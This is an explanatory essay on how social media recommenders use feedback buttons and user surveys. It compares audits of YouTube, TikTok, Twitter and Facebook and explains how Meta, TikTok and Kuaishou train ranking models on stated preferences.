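Two audits of YouTube from around 2022 reached very different conclusions. Mozilla's experiment randomly assigned participants to groups, and the extension's button sent YouTube one of four signals, or none, depending on the group. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos the participant had rejected.

Liu and colleagues used automated accounts instead. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right or criticism of religion, and then repeated one action 40 times. The researchers compared the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations before and after. The table shows both results alongside the survey participants' views.

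| Action | Knew of it | Users' rating (1–5) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 4.1 | 43% | 49% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 3.8 | 29% | 77% |
| Not interested | 56% | 3.4 | 11% | 88% |
| Dislike | 94% | 2.5 | 12% | 45% |

"Not interested" comes last in Mozilla's audit and first in the one that used automated accounts, most likely because the automated accounts used it more persistently. They pressed a button up to 40 times on a single topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* counts 30,314 rejected videos from 6,147 volunteers, about five each over almost seven months. Those videos could be on any number of topics, and the volunteers kept watching whatever they liked. A button can therefore be much more effective when someone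 uses it relentlessly than when they use it occasionally. The users' ratings follow almost the same order as Mozilla's results, which suggests that Mozilla's experiment is closer to ordinary experience.

Mozilla set a demanding standard, though. It counted any later video similar to a rejected one as a bad recommendation, while conceding that a single button press should not necessarily suppress a whole topic. According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This defence is reasonable for political videos, but less so for the war footage that some volunteers kept seeing after rejecting it.

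The audits found that the buttons affect recommendations beside a video less than those on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any of the actions on recommendations beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube gives past feedback less weight there because it can already use the current video to predict what might hold the viewer's attention.

A newer audit looked at TikTok, where users reach "Not interested" through the share menu or by a long press on the video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained an account to like one topic and then replayed its viewing history to TikTok from new accounts. The copies started with the same log, so the researchers could test what happened when they behaved differently. In a first test with cooking videos, the topic made up the following shares of the next 200 videos:

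| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was indistinguishable from that of an account with no history of liking cooking. These accounts watched each video before rejecting it, so the stated opinion outweighed the behaviour just before it. The button's advantage over skipping was less reliable in the main experiment, where pressing it worked better in three of five runs each for cooking and fitness, and in four of five for sports betting.

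Some accounts then stopped objecting and started watching videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if one of these accounts received significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that kept objecting. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had objected by skipping, and in 5 of 15 when they had pressed "Not interested". *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that rejected topics can return within minutes after people stop pressing the button, but the accounts in the experiment had also resumed watching.

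That detail matters for judging TikTok. If Marta rejects videos of quarrels on Monday and watches one to the end on Friday, she may have changed her mind, or she may have done what she was trying to stop doing. Calling this a "relapse" assumes she still wanted to stop. A system that lets Friday's viewing cancel Monday's request treats her as having changed her mind, though it has no way to check whether she did.

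Automated accounts are also more narrowly focused than people, who might replace the old interest with a new one, so Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users will see effects of the same size.

### How far to trust an answer

Stated opinions can mislead even with better buttons and more surveys. Workshop participants had often found that people gave significantly different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. They had found the same when people were asked whether they liked a post and whether they thought it was good for the world.

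This gives the company some control over the answer, because it chooses the question. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. Users would then be sincerely answering a question chosen to support a conclusion the platform had already reached.

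People also rate generously. They mostly give fours and fives on five-point scales, partly because "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This scale separates good videos from excellent ones, but it puts dull and repellent videos together under "not good".

Then there is the matter of who answers. Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 500 enthusiasts and 500 occasional users:

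| Group | Would say "I like it" | Answer the survey | Answers | Of which "I like it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80% | 4% | 20 | 16 |
| Occasional users | 40% | 1% | 5 | 2 |

In the survey, 18 of 25 answers are likes, or 72%, although the true figure is 60%. Yu and colleagues correct for this by predicting how likely each person is to respond and weighting each answer by one over that probability. An enthusiast's answer then counts 25 times and an occasional user's 100 times, which gives (16 × 25 + 2 × 100) / 1,000 = 60%. The correction works only for differences in response rates the model can predict. The bias remains if annoyed people are more likely to answer than contented people who look the same in the data.

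Controls have a worse selection problem than surveys. Platforms at least choose survey recipients at random, but a small minority of users presses most of the buttons. Some of these users do so strategically. A 2019 study of Twitter found people reporting posts to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause. Some platforms now cap the influence of such signals or score users for trustworthiness. A cap also limits the influence of people who report many posts because they see many that deserve it.

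Even when a user presses a feedback button sincerely, the reason can be unclear. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), "Not interested" was the most common kind of explicit feedback, used by 21 participants. Some pressed it because the subject bored them, others because the post was an advertisement or badly made. Several wanted more variety, so they may have rejected a subject they liked but had seen too often.

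Li and colleagues compared Kuaishou users' survey answers with their behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people engaged less, so the answers are not random taps. But this comparison can't show which is right when an answer and the behaviour conflict, and those are the cases where a platform needs a survey.

Almost all the opinions used in ranking are predicted. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, although some did better. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation may be impossible to predict, because the same person might answer differently on another day. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for instance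 between cats and politics.

A prediction that has a correlation of 0.2 with Marta's answers is a poor guide to whether she will like a particular video, but a ranking system chooses from many. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, her answers for the tenth of videos with the highest predictions will average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. A weak prediction can therefore improve a feed noticeably even if it is wrong about many of the videos in it.

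### What rare objections add

Objections can also contain information that the rest of the log lacks. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* found videos in Kuaishou's data that people had watched for a long time and still marked as unwanted. In *CLEAR* (2026), users reviewed the interests a recommender had inferred for them. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without any personal interest. Marta would probably reject her inferred interest in magnesium for the same reason.

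Facebook tested whether a ranking model could make use of such objections. Its negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, according to a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The company nevertheless trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict whether a user would dislike something. Adding the prediction to the ranking had these effects:

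| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Post was "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Post helped people understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post led to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

The first three measures come from surveys, so the model did more than reduce clicks on the X. People's objections to some posts helped predict which others they would find worthwhile. The gains are modest, but they came from far less data than likes provide.

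A model can learn from such a rare signal because it pools objections from all users. If a post has 10,000 positive reactions and 50 negative ones, the 50 may be enough for the model to learn what sort of person objects to it. Marta's "hate" on line 10 could therefore stop the system from showing the fight over the television to a stranger with similar habits, even if the next video it shows Marta is another quarrel.

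## What changes when a feed follows stated preferences

Facebook added predicted objections to its ranking as one term among many. But to see what a feed would contain if stated preferences alone set the order, researchers need users' answers about every post in it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected such answers from Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. X has since replaced Twitter's ranking model, so their figures describe an older system.

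### The Twitter audit

The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that covered the Twitter homepage with an overlay and copied the first ten posts from their engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both sets, leaving about 18 different posts. Participants answered questions about each one, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. Some took part up to four times, so there were 1,730 completed surveys.

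The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in both the chronological feed and the ranked one. Any difference between the two must come from the ranking, including any posts it adds from accounts the person doesn't follow.

Participants said how angry, sad, anxious and happy each post's author seemed, and how strongly they felt each emotion themselves. For political posts, they also said which way the post leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. To measure stated preferences, the study asked a single question, whether participants wanted to be shown posts like this one, and they could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

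The researchers registered their 26 outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards. With that many tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance even if the ranking had no effect, but the significant results remained significant after a correction for this. The table shows the main differences between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

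| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

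A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, here the scores for the chronological feed. If those scores averaged 1.5 on the five-step anger scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4, an effect of 0.47 standard deviations would raise the average to about 1.69. If the scores also followed a bell curve, that effect would move a score in the middle up to the 68th percentile. An effect of 0.24 would move it to the 59th, and an effect of 0.06 only to the 52nd.

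The three rows on partisanship, hostility and feelings towards the other side count a non-political post as zero, so the engagement feed could score higher on them just by containing more politics. That can't explain the +0.75 for anger, which compares political posts only with other political posts. Readers' own biases probably don't explain the differences either, because the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it labelled the posts' anger, leaning and hostility.

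Readers felt more of all four emotions with the engagement feed, including happiness (+0.12) and anger. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier but less angry, since platforms keep the changes that bring people back.

The last row shows the gap between what people do and what they say they want. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement feed. But the audit's participants said they wanted its posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political posts less. So the engagement feed's posts on other subjects must have been more welcome, or it must have shown a larger share of the subjects people liked. Engagement ranking failed most clearly on political posts, and the audit doesn't show that it serves people badly in general.

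### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The simulated feed's effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from the engagement feed's.

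The researchers tested a variant that breaks ties by hostility instead of at random. Suppose a left-leaning reader has room for two of these four posts:

| Post | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | Yes | 1 |
| A left-wing author mocks conservatives | Indifferent | 0 |
| A conservative argues politely for lower taxes | Indifferent | 0 |
| A conservative mocks the left | No | −1 |

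The photo takes first place. A random draw gives second place to the left-wing mockery half the time, while the variant always gives it to the polite conservative. In the Twitter data, this rule greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more of their own side. It could have such a large effect because ties are common when there are only three possible answers. But it can't remove a hostile post that the reader asked for. It is also a mild form of ranking by chosen values, because it adds a preference for civility that she never stated.

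The simulation picked ten posts from a pool of only about 18, and engagement ranking had selected about half of that pool. The pool may have contained few polite posts from political opponents. A platform has far more posts to choose from, so a real feed built this way might lean less towards the reader's own side.

The simulation, however, knew each reader's answer about every post, which no platform does. As noted earlier, one platform's predictions of such answers correlated at only about 0.2 with the real ones. A working version would have to rely on predictions, so it would differ less from an engagement feed than the simulated one did. Part of the drop in anger also follows from the method, since someone who has just reported that a post made her angry is likely to say that she doesn't want more like it.

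The audit measured each feed at a single moment. Over the years, ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write, so the chronological feed already contained some of ranking's effects. The differences in the table are therefore probably smaller than ranking's full effect. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole: 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The higher share of Democrats is unlikely to explain the political results, because nearly all of them held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

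### Race on Facebook and politics on Twitter

In an audit of 662 American Facebook users, Agan and colleagues found that News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by people of another race. In India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. Users' ratings of how much they wanted to see a post hardly differed between posts from their own group and posts from the other. A News Feed that followed these ratings would have favoured the user's own group less, although the researchers did not build one.

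They attribute the gap to automatic behaviour. In a separate survey, 300 people described their choices of friends as more deliberate than their reactions to posts on all nine measures, and the largest difference was in how careful they were. A recommender can then magnify a slight bias. Suppose people click on 51% of posts by their own group and 50% of otherwise identical posts by another. Individual clicks vary so much that the difference is barely visible, but a model that ranks posts by predicted click rate will put their own group's posts first every time.

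The ratings were probably sincere. None of the 50 people the researchers asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, and to hide a preference for their own group, participants would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts.

The Twitter and Facebook results can both be right, because ranking by stated preference removes only the part of a bias that people don't endorse when asked. The figures below are invented to illustrate this:

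| | Own group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of a friend, rating | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Race of a friend, engagement | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Political side, rating | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Political side, engagement | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A friend's race has little bearing on whether a post is worth reading, so the gap disappears when people rate the posts. A post's politics are part of its content, and someone can dislike them even after thinking it over. People engage with opponents' posts they don't want, for instance by stopping to argue, and switching from engagement to ratings then widens the gap. The two audits also covered different relationships, since Facebook's posts came largely from friends, while a political opponent on Twitter may well be a stranger.

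Agan and colleagues propose a correction in which a platform would survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post get more clicks than their ratings justify, and adjust the ranking of all such posts. This should raise posts by friends of another race on Facebook, but it could push posts by political opponents further down on Twitter.

Stated preferences don't always favour people's own political side, though. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build an ideal news feed from 15 posts. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as one ranked by engagement and had more trustworthy sources near the top.

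However, the participants were choosing for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers also selected people who engaged with low-quality news but said they wanted little of it. People may value diversity when they design a feed for somebody else and still answer "no" when an opponent's post appears in their own. Both are stated preferences, but they would produce different feeds.

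### Later audits of X and other platforms

Later work supports the finding that ranking changes the mix of posts. In the 2023 experiment on X described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues also compared the first 100 posts of each participant's two feeds. In the algorithmic feed, posts by political activists were 27% more common, posts by entertainment accounts were about 21% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one.

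Researchers have also measured which politicians gain from the ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a 2025 reanalysis of the Twitter audit's data, describes an earlier study by Twitter staff and academics of a randomised group of about two million users. That study found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it favoured the political extremes. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that politicians from the right-wing populist party AfD wrote 15% of all posts by politicians, but their posts made up about 38% of the politicians' posts in X's "For You" feed. The feed may have shown AfD posts more often simply because they attracted more engagement.

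The German audit also found that only 20% of posts in the "For You" feed came from accounts the user followed. Following an account is one of the few deliberate choices most users make about their feed, and it now has little direct effect on what they see there.

These three studies can't confirm the result for stated preferences because none of them asked people whether they wanted the posts. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, in which 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes and 29% preferred the baseline.

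A feed can reduce hostility without becoming more enjoyable. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings that promoted constructive or informative posts, among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but people reported slightly fewer positive experiences. They still spent about 19 seconds more a day on X, though they spent less time on Facebook and Reddit. By contrast, Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

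Engagement ranking doesn't always produce more engagement either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of the months.

### Which feed people say they want

When asked about whole feeds, most Americans with a preference choose the chronological one. In YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

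Frequent users may adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, as Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests, but people who already like algorithmic feeds also have more reason to use them often. Age could produce the same pattern. In an earlier poll, YouGov found adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. A single poll can't separate these explanations, and the link between heavy use and liking the algorithm may not hold everywhere. Among the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited, those with the chronological feed were slightly older and used X slightly more often than the rest.

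Only 24% of those X users had the chronological feed switched on before the study, far below the 46% in the poll. This gap doesn't show that poll respondents were insincere. The poll covered Americans in general, and X's default was the algorithmic feed, so users had to switch to the chronological one themselves. Some people may also approve of both. In an older poll, YouGov asked whether each way of ordering posts was a good idea, and 76% said yes to chronological order and 48% to algorithmic order.

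A platform that learns from its interaction log gives the most weight to its heaviest users. If they are a tenth of adults but produce half of all interactions, weighting each person's preference by their number of interactions would shrink the chronological feed's lead in the 2026 poll from 20 points to about 8. People who left because they disliked the feed would not count at all.

### Why neither side is automatically the true preference

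The evidence indicates that what people do differs from what they say they want, but the size of the gap varies. On Twitter it was clearest for political posts, and on Facebook it depended on who had written the post. A platform that replaced all its engagement signals with stated preferences would therefore change many predictions that were already about right.

Survey answers can be hasty, so when they conflict with behaviour, they don't always fit the two-selves model, in which the stated preference is considered and the behaviour is impulsive. The Twitter survey took about 30 minutes and asked at least ten questions about each of some 18 posts, which leaves at most about ten seconds per answer. Someone who rejects an opponent's post that quickly may be reacting to the author's name or tone, and might answer differently with time to consider whether the post told her something new.

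People's behaviour can also contain information that their stated preferences leave out. A person may say she doesn't want her opponents' posts because she finds them unpleasant, but still read them to learn what the other side thinks. Removing them would defeat her purpose. Asking her why she read a post, or asking a week later whether she was glad she did, would provide better evidence than assuming that either her behaviour or her stated preference is always right.

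Even a reader who answers carefully can want conflicting things. Marta wants to be well informed, but she might also say "no" to every post by the party she votes against. A feed ranked by her answers about single posts would rank those posts low, because nobody asked her whether she wanted to be well informed.

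## Training the ranking model on survey answers

The stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues simulated required an answer from every reader about every post. A platform that gets one survey answer per 10,000 views has to predict the rest. YouTube was predicting survey answers by 2017, and TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou have since described their own versions publicly.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

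Jim McFadden, an engineer at YouTube, watched a graduation speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good, but nothing in the company's data recorded how much he had liked it. To fill this gap, YouTube began surveying nearly 10% of its users, according to a 2017 report in Arab News. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst".

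YouTube later called its measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who didn't answer the survey, and the company checks these predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that YouTube still uses survey responses to measure satisfaction.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, explain how such a model works in a large commercial recommender. They worked at Google but don't name the product. The method has four steps:

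1. The system asks users to rate an item sampled from those they recently watched or read.
2. One part of a neural network learns to predict who will answer. About 2% do, and people are more likely to answer about items they liked.
3. Another part learns to predict the rating from features of the user, the item and the context, such as the time of day.
4. The ranking formula combines the predicted rating with the usual predictions of engagement.

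The second step corrects the third, with the weighting that TikTok also uses to allow for who responds:

loss = Σ (rating − predicted rating)² / P(answers)

Under this weighting, an answer from someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of responding would count as 1,000 answers, so a single accidental tap could distort the model. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore limit the weights to a fixed range, which leaves some of the bias. In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, with the largest reduction among people who seldom answer surveys. People who answer most often had slightly more unsatisfying experiences than before.

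Yu and colleagues at TikTok measure a model's accuracy by how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5, and their final satisfaction model scored 0.77. But a model can do well on this test by learning which users are easily pleased, which doesn't help it rank different videos for the same person. Hardly anyone answers surveys about enough videos to test the model on one person at a time, so for that test they used likes, shares and favourites instead, and the score fell to 0.72. Those are measures of engagement, so the test can't show how well the model ranks videos by Marta's satisfaction when her behaviour and her opinion differ.

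The TikTok system also predicts whether users would call a video inappropriate and why. After the system launched, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. An earlier improvement to the model had raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

### Meta's question about interests

Facebook surveys people in a random share of viewing sessions on Reels, its short-video feed. They answer one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a five-point scale. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and uses them to train what it calls the User True Interest Survey model.

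This model is small. Its main inputs are predictions that the ranking model already makes, such as the chance of a like, so it has to learn only how those predictions relate to the answers. A simple model of this kind is a logistic regression:

P(match) = σ( b + Σ weight × P(action) )

Here b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights come from fitting the formula to survey answers. With some invented weights and b = −1, two of Marta's videos might come out like this:

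| | Weight | Neighbours quarrel over a hedge | How to sharpen a kitchen knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(long view) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| P(like) | 4 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| P("hate") | −20 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Sum, including b | | −0.76 | −0.24 |
| P(match) | | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Marta is four times as likely to finish the quarrel video as the knife video, but the knife video gets the higher score. Survey answers give engineers a basis for choosing such weights, which the log alone couldn't provide. But the model would also give 0.32 for a stranger who loves quarrels and has the same predicted actions as Marta. Meta adds features of the video and of the user's habits, which should distinguish between some of these users.

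Before the survey, Meta inferred interests from rules of thumb. Their precision, the share of their matches that users agreed with, was 48.3%. The new model's precision is 63.2%. Its recall, the share of all matching videos that it finds, is 66.1%, up from 45.4%. Its accuracy, the share of all its judgments that are right, is 71.5%, up from 59.5%. Social Media Today reported a rise from 48.3% to "more than 70%", apparently by comparing the old precision with the new accuracy.

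Both sets of figures imply that users said about 39% of the surveyed videos matched their interests. For 1,000 videos, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Older rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked as matching | 369 | 411 |
| Picked, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Matching videos missed | 215 | 133 |

The older rules were slightly less accurate than labelling every video a mismatch, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The new model is clearly better, though more than a third of its picks are still wrong.

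The feed modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one. Meta tested this on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

### Meta's question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a survey question about how likely users were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers of answers to the question about interests and to "Was this video worth your time?" The surveys appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones that people had skipped, whereas Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for a while.

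The researchers first checked that people understood the question about returning. Eight people talked through their answers in interviews, and seven consistently distinguished it from the questions about interest and "worth your time". In the main survey data, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

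The main test was whether a survey answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. The researchers started with a model that used 28 days of behaviour, the current day's activity and details of the video, then added one survey answer at a time.

| Added to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
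| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Five percentage points is a lot for one answer about one video, so the answer may mostly reflect how people use the app, not what they thought of the video. Someone who opens Facebook every morning can truthfully say "very likely" after almost any video. If the answers mostly measure this habit, promoting videos that get more "very likely" answers will bring few people back.

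The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking. A video gets a fixed bonus if p, its predicted chance of a "likely" answer, is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, the video loses β(0.38 − p), where β is a constant that engineers choose. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.18, the penalty is 0.10. Videos between the two thresholds keep their scores, so the system acts only on its more confident predictions.

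In a 14-day A/B test, the change increased the number of sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. Such a small effect fits the suspicion that the answers largely reflect habit. Complaints fell by much more, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%. The change therefore seems to have been better at removing videos people disliked than at giving them reasons to return.

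### Kuaishou's separate path for survey answers

Both Meta systems leave the main model's predictions unchanged and build a small model on top. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou wanted the answers to change the main model itself, which learns continuously from new behaviour. Their system, EASQ, uses three methods to keep the 10,000 views for each answer from outweighing it.

The first is a separate set of parameters. A layer of the main model multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers, W. EASQ adds a second product that uses two thin tables, A and B:

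h = Wx

h_survey = BAx

If W has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, together they contain 8,192 numbers, few enough to learn from sparse data. Engineers often use this technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to adjust language models with less computing power.

The second is to control which errors can change which numbers. Training normally passes its corrections back to every number that contributed to a prediction. EASQ blocks some of them. In the formulas below, square brackets mark a value that the model uses but that the task's errors cannot change:

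input for predicting behaviour = h + [h_survey]

input for predicting survey answers = [h] + h_survey

Errors in predicting behaviour therefore update W but not A or B, and errors in predicting survey answers update A and B but not W. This prevents thousands of views from overwriting what the model learned from one survey answer, and prevents one careless answer from making its predictions of behaviour worse.

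So far the answers would influence the main model only through the added term. The third part is a preference loss, which pulls the main model's ranking towards the answers. Each input feeds its own group of small networks, which produce a main score y and a survey score s for every video. The survey score learns from pairs in which the questionnaire favoured one video over the other. The preference loss then compares the two scores on each pair:

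loss = −ln σ( 0.1 × [ ln(y⁺/s⁺) − ln(y⁻/s⁻) ] )

The plus sign marks the video with the better answer and the minus sign the other one. Suppose Marta said that she was satisfied with a cooking video and dissatisfied with a quarrel. The survey scores are 0.7 and 0.3, in line with her answers, and the loss depends on the main scores as follows:

| Main score, cooking | Main score, quarrel | Loss |
|---|---|---|
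| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.758 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.667 |

Training to reduce this loss reverses the main model's order and then widens the gap. The factor of 0.1 keeps each correction small. The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between two replies. DPO normally compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Li and colleagues use the survey scores instead of the copy, which would soon be out of date in a system that trains continuously.

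Once training has updated the model, the feed ranks videos by the main score only. When Li and colleagues removed each component in turn, performance fell most without the low-rank tables. They also ran a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app:

| Outcome | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
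| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These are relative changes. If half of all answers had been "satisfied" before, a 0.929% rise would mean about five more per thousand. Someone who watched for an hour a day would watch about 20 seconds longer. Li and colleagues describe the gains in viewing as evidence of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization", but a seven-day test is too short to distinguish between the two.

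### Correcting biased labels without more surveys

Questionnaires are scarce, so two other Kuaishou papers present methods meant to estimate satisfaction more accurately from behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that different behaviours often favour different videos. Marta is likely to watch a quarrel for longer than her friend's song, but more likely to press like on the song. The paper uses the term "satisfaction label bias" for the gap between the ranking these signals give on average and the ranking by true satisfaction.

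Their model, UAME, gives each video a predicted score μ and a variance σ², which measures how uncertain the score is. The probability that video i should rank above video j is

P = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. If the scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.1, P is 0.87. With variances of 1, it falls to 0.64. Training links high variance to videos on which the behavioural signals disagree, and gives pairs with high total variance more weight. Without this weighting, Shao and colleagues argue, easy pairs on which all the signals agree would dominate the learning.

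Across 3 million samples, the variance had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the behavioural ranking and the ranking from satisfaction questionnaires. This suggests that a platform can detect where its behavioural labels are least trustworthy without surveying anyone.

Knowing where the labels are unreliable doesn't reveal the right answer, however. Suppose that five of eight behavioural signals favour the quarrel and three favour the song. Considered on its own, this pair has the lowest loss at P = 5/8 in favour of the quarrel, whatever its weight. The weight only changes how strongly training pushes the model towards that figure. In an offline test, adding UAME to EASQ, which does learn from questionnaires, improved the match with people's answers, raising the share of cases with a satisfying video in first place from 48.5% to 53.1%. Shao and colleagues report only behaviour for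 the online test, including a 0.22% rise in watch time over EASQ alone.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DrEM*, address a different error. Ranking models often learn from predicted behaviour, because nobody has yet reacted to most of the candidates. If the predictions are noisy, some pairs will be in the wrong order. DrEM estimates the probability ε that this has happened to a pair and uses the loss

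[ (1 − ε) × loss for the given order − ε × loss for the reverse order ] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the loss for the given order is weighted by 1.33 and the loss for the reverse order by −0.33. If a fifth of the pairs are in the wrong order, the errors cancel on average over many pairs, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. A label is correct here if it matches what people would do. DrEM estimates the noise by comparing predicted with observed behaviour and uses no survey answers, so it would remove random errors about how long Marta will watch a quarrel, but it would not account for the fact that she may watch one without wanting to.

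### Whether people are better off

Meta and Kuaishou report more engagement from all their systems trained on surveys, along with better survey answers or fewer complaints. The obvious explanation is that people watched more and came back more often because they got videos they valued more. The same results could also appear if the companies had chosen the survey, and how to use it, because it increased viewing.

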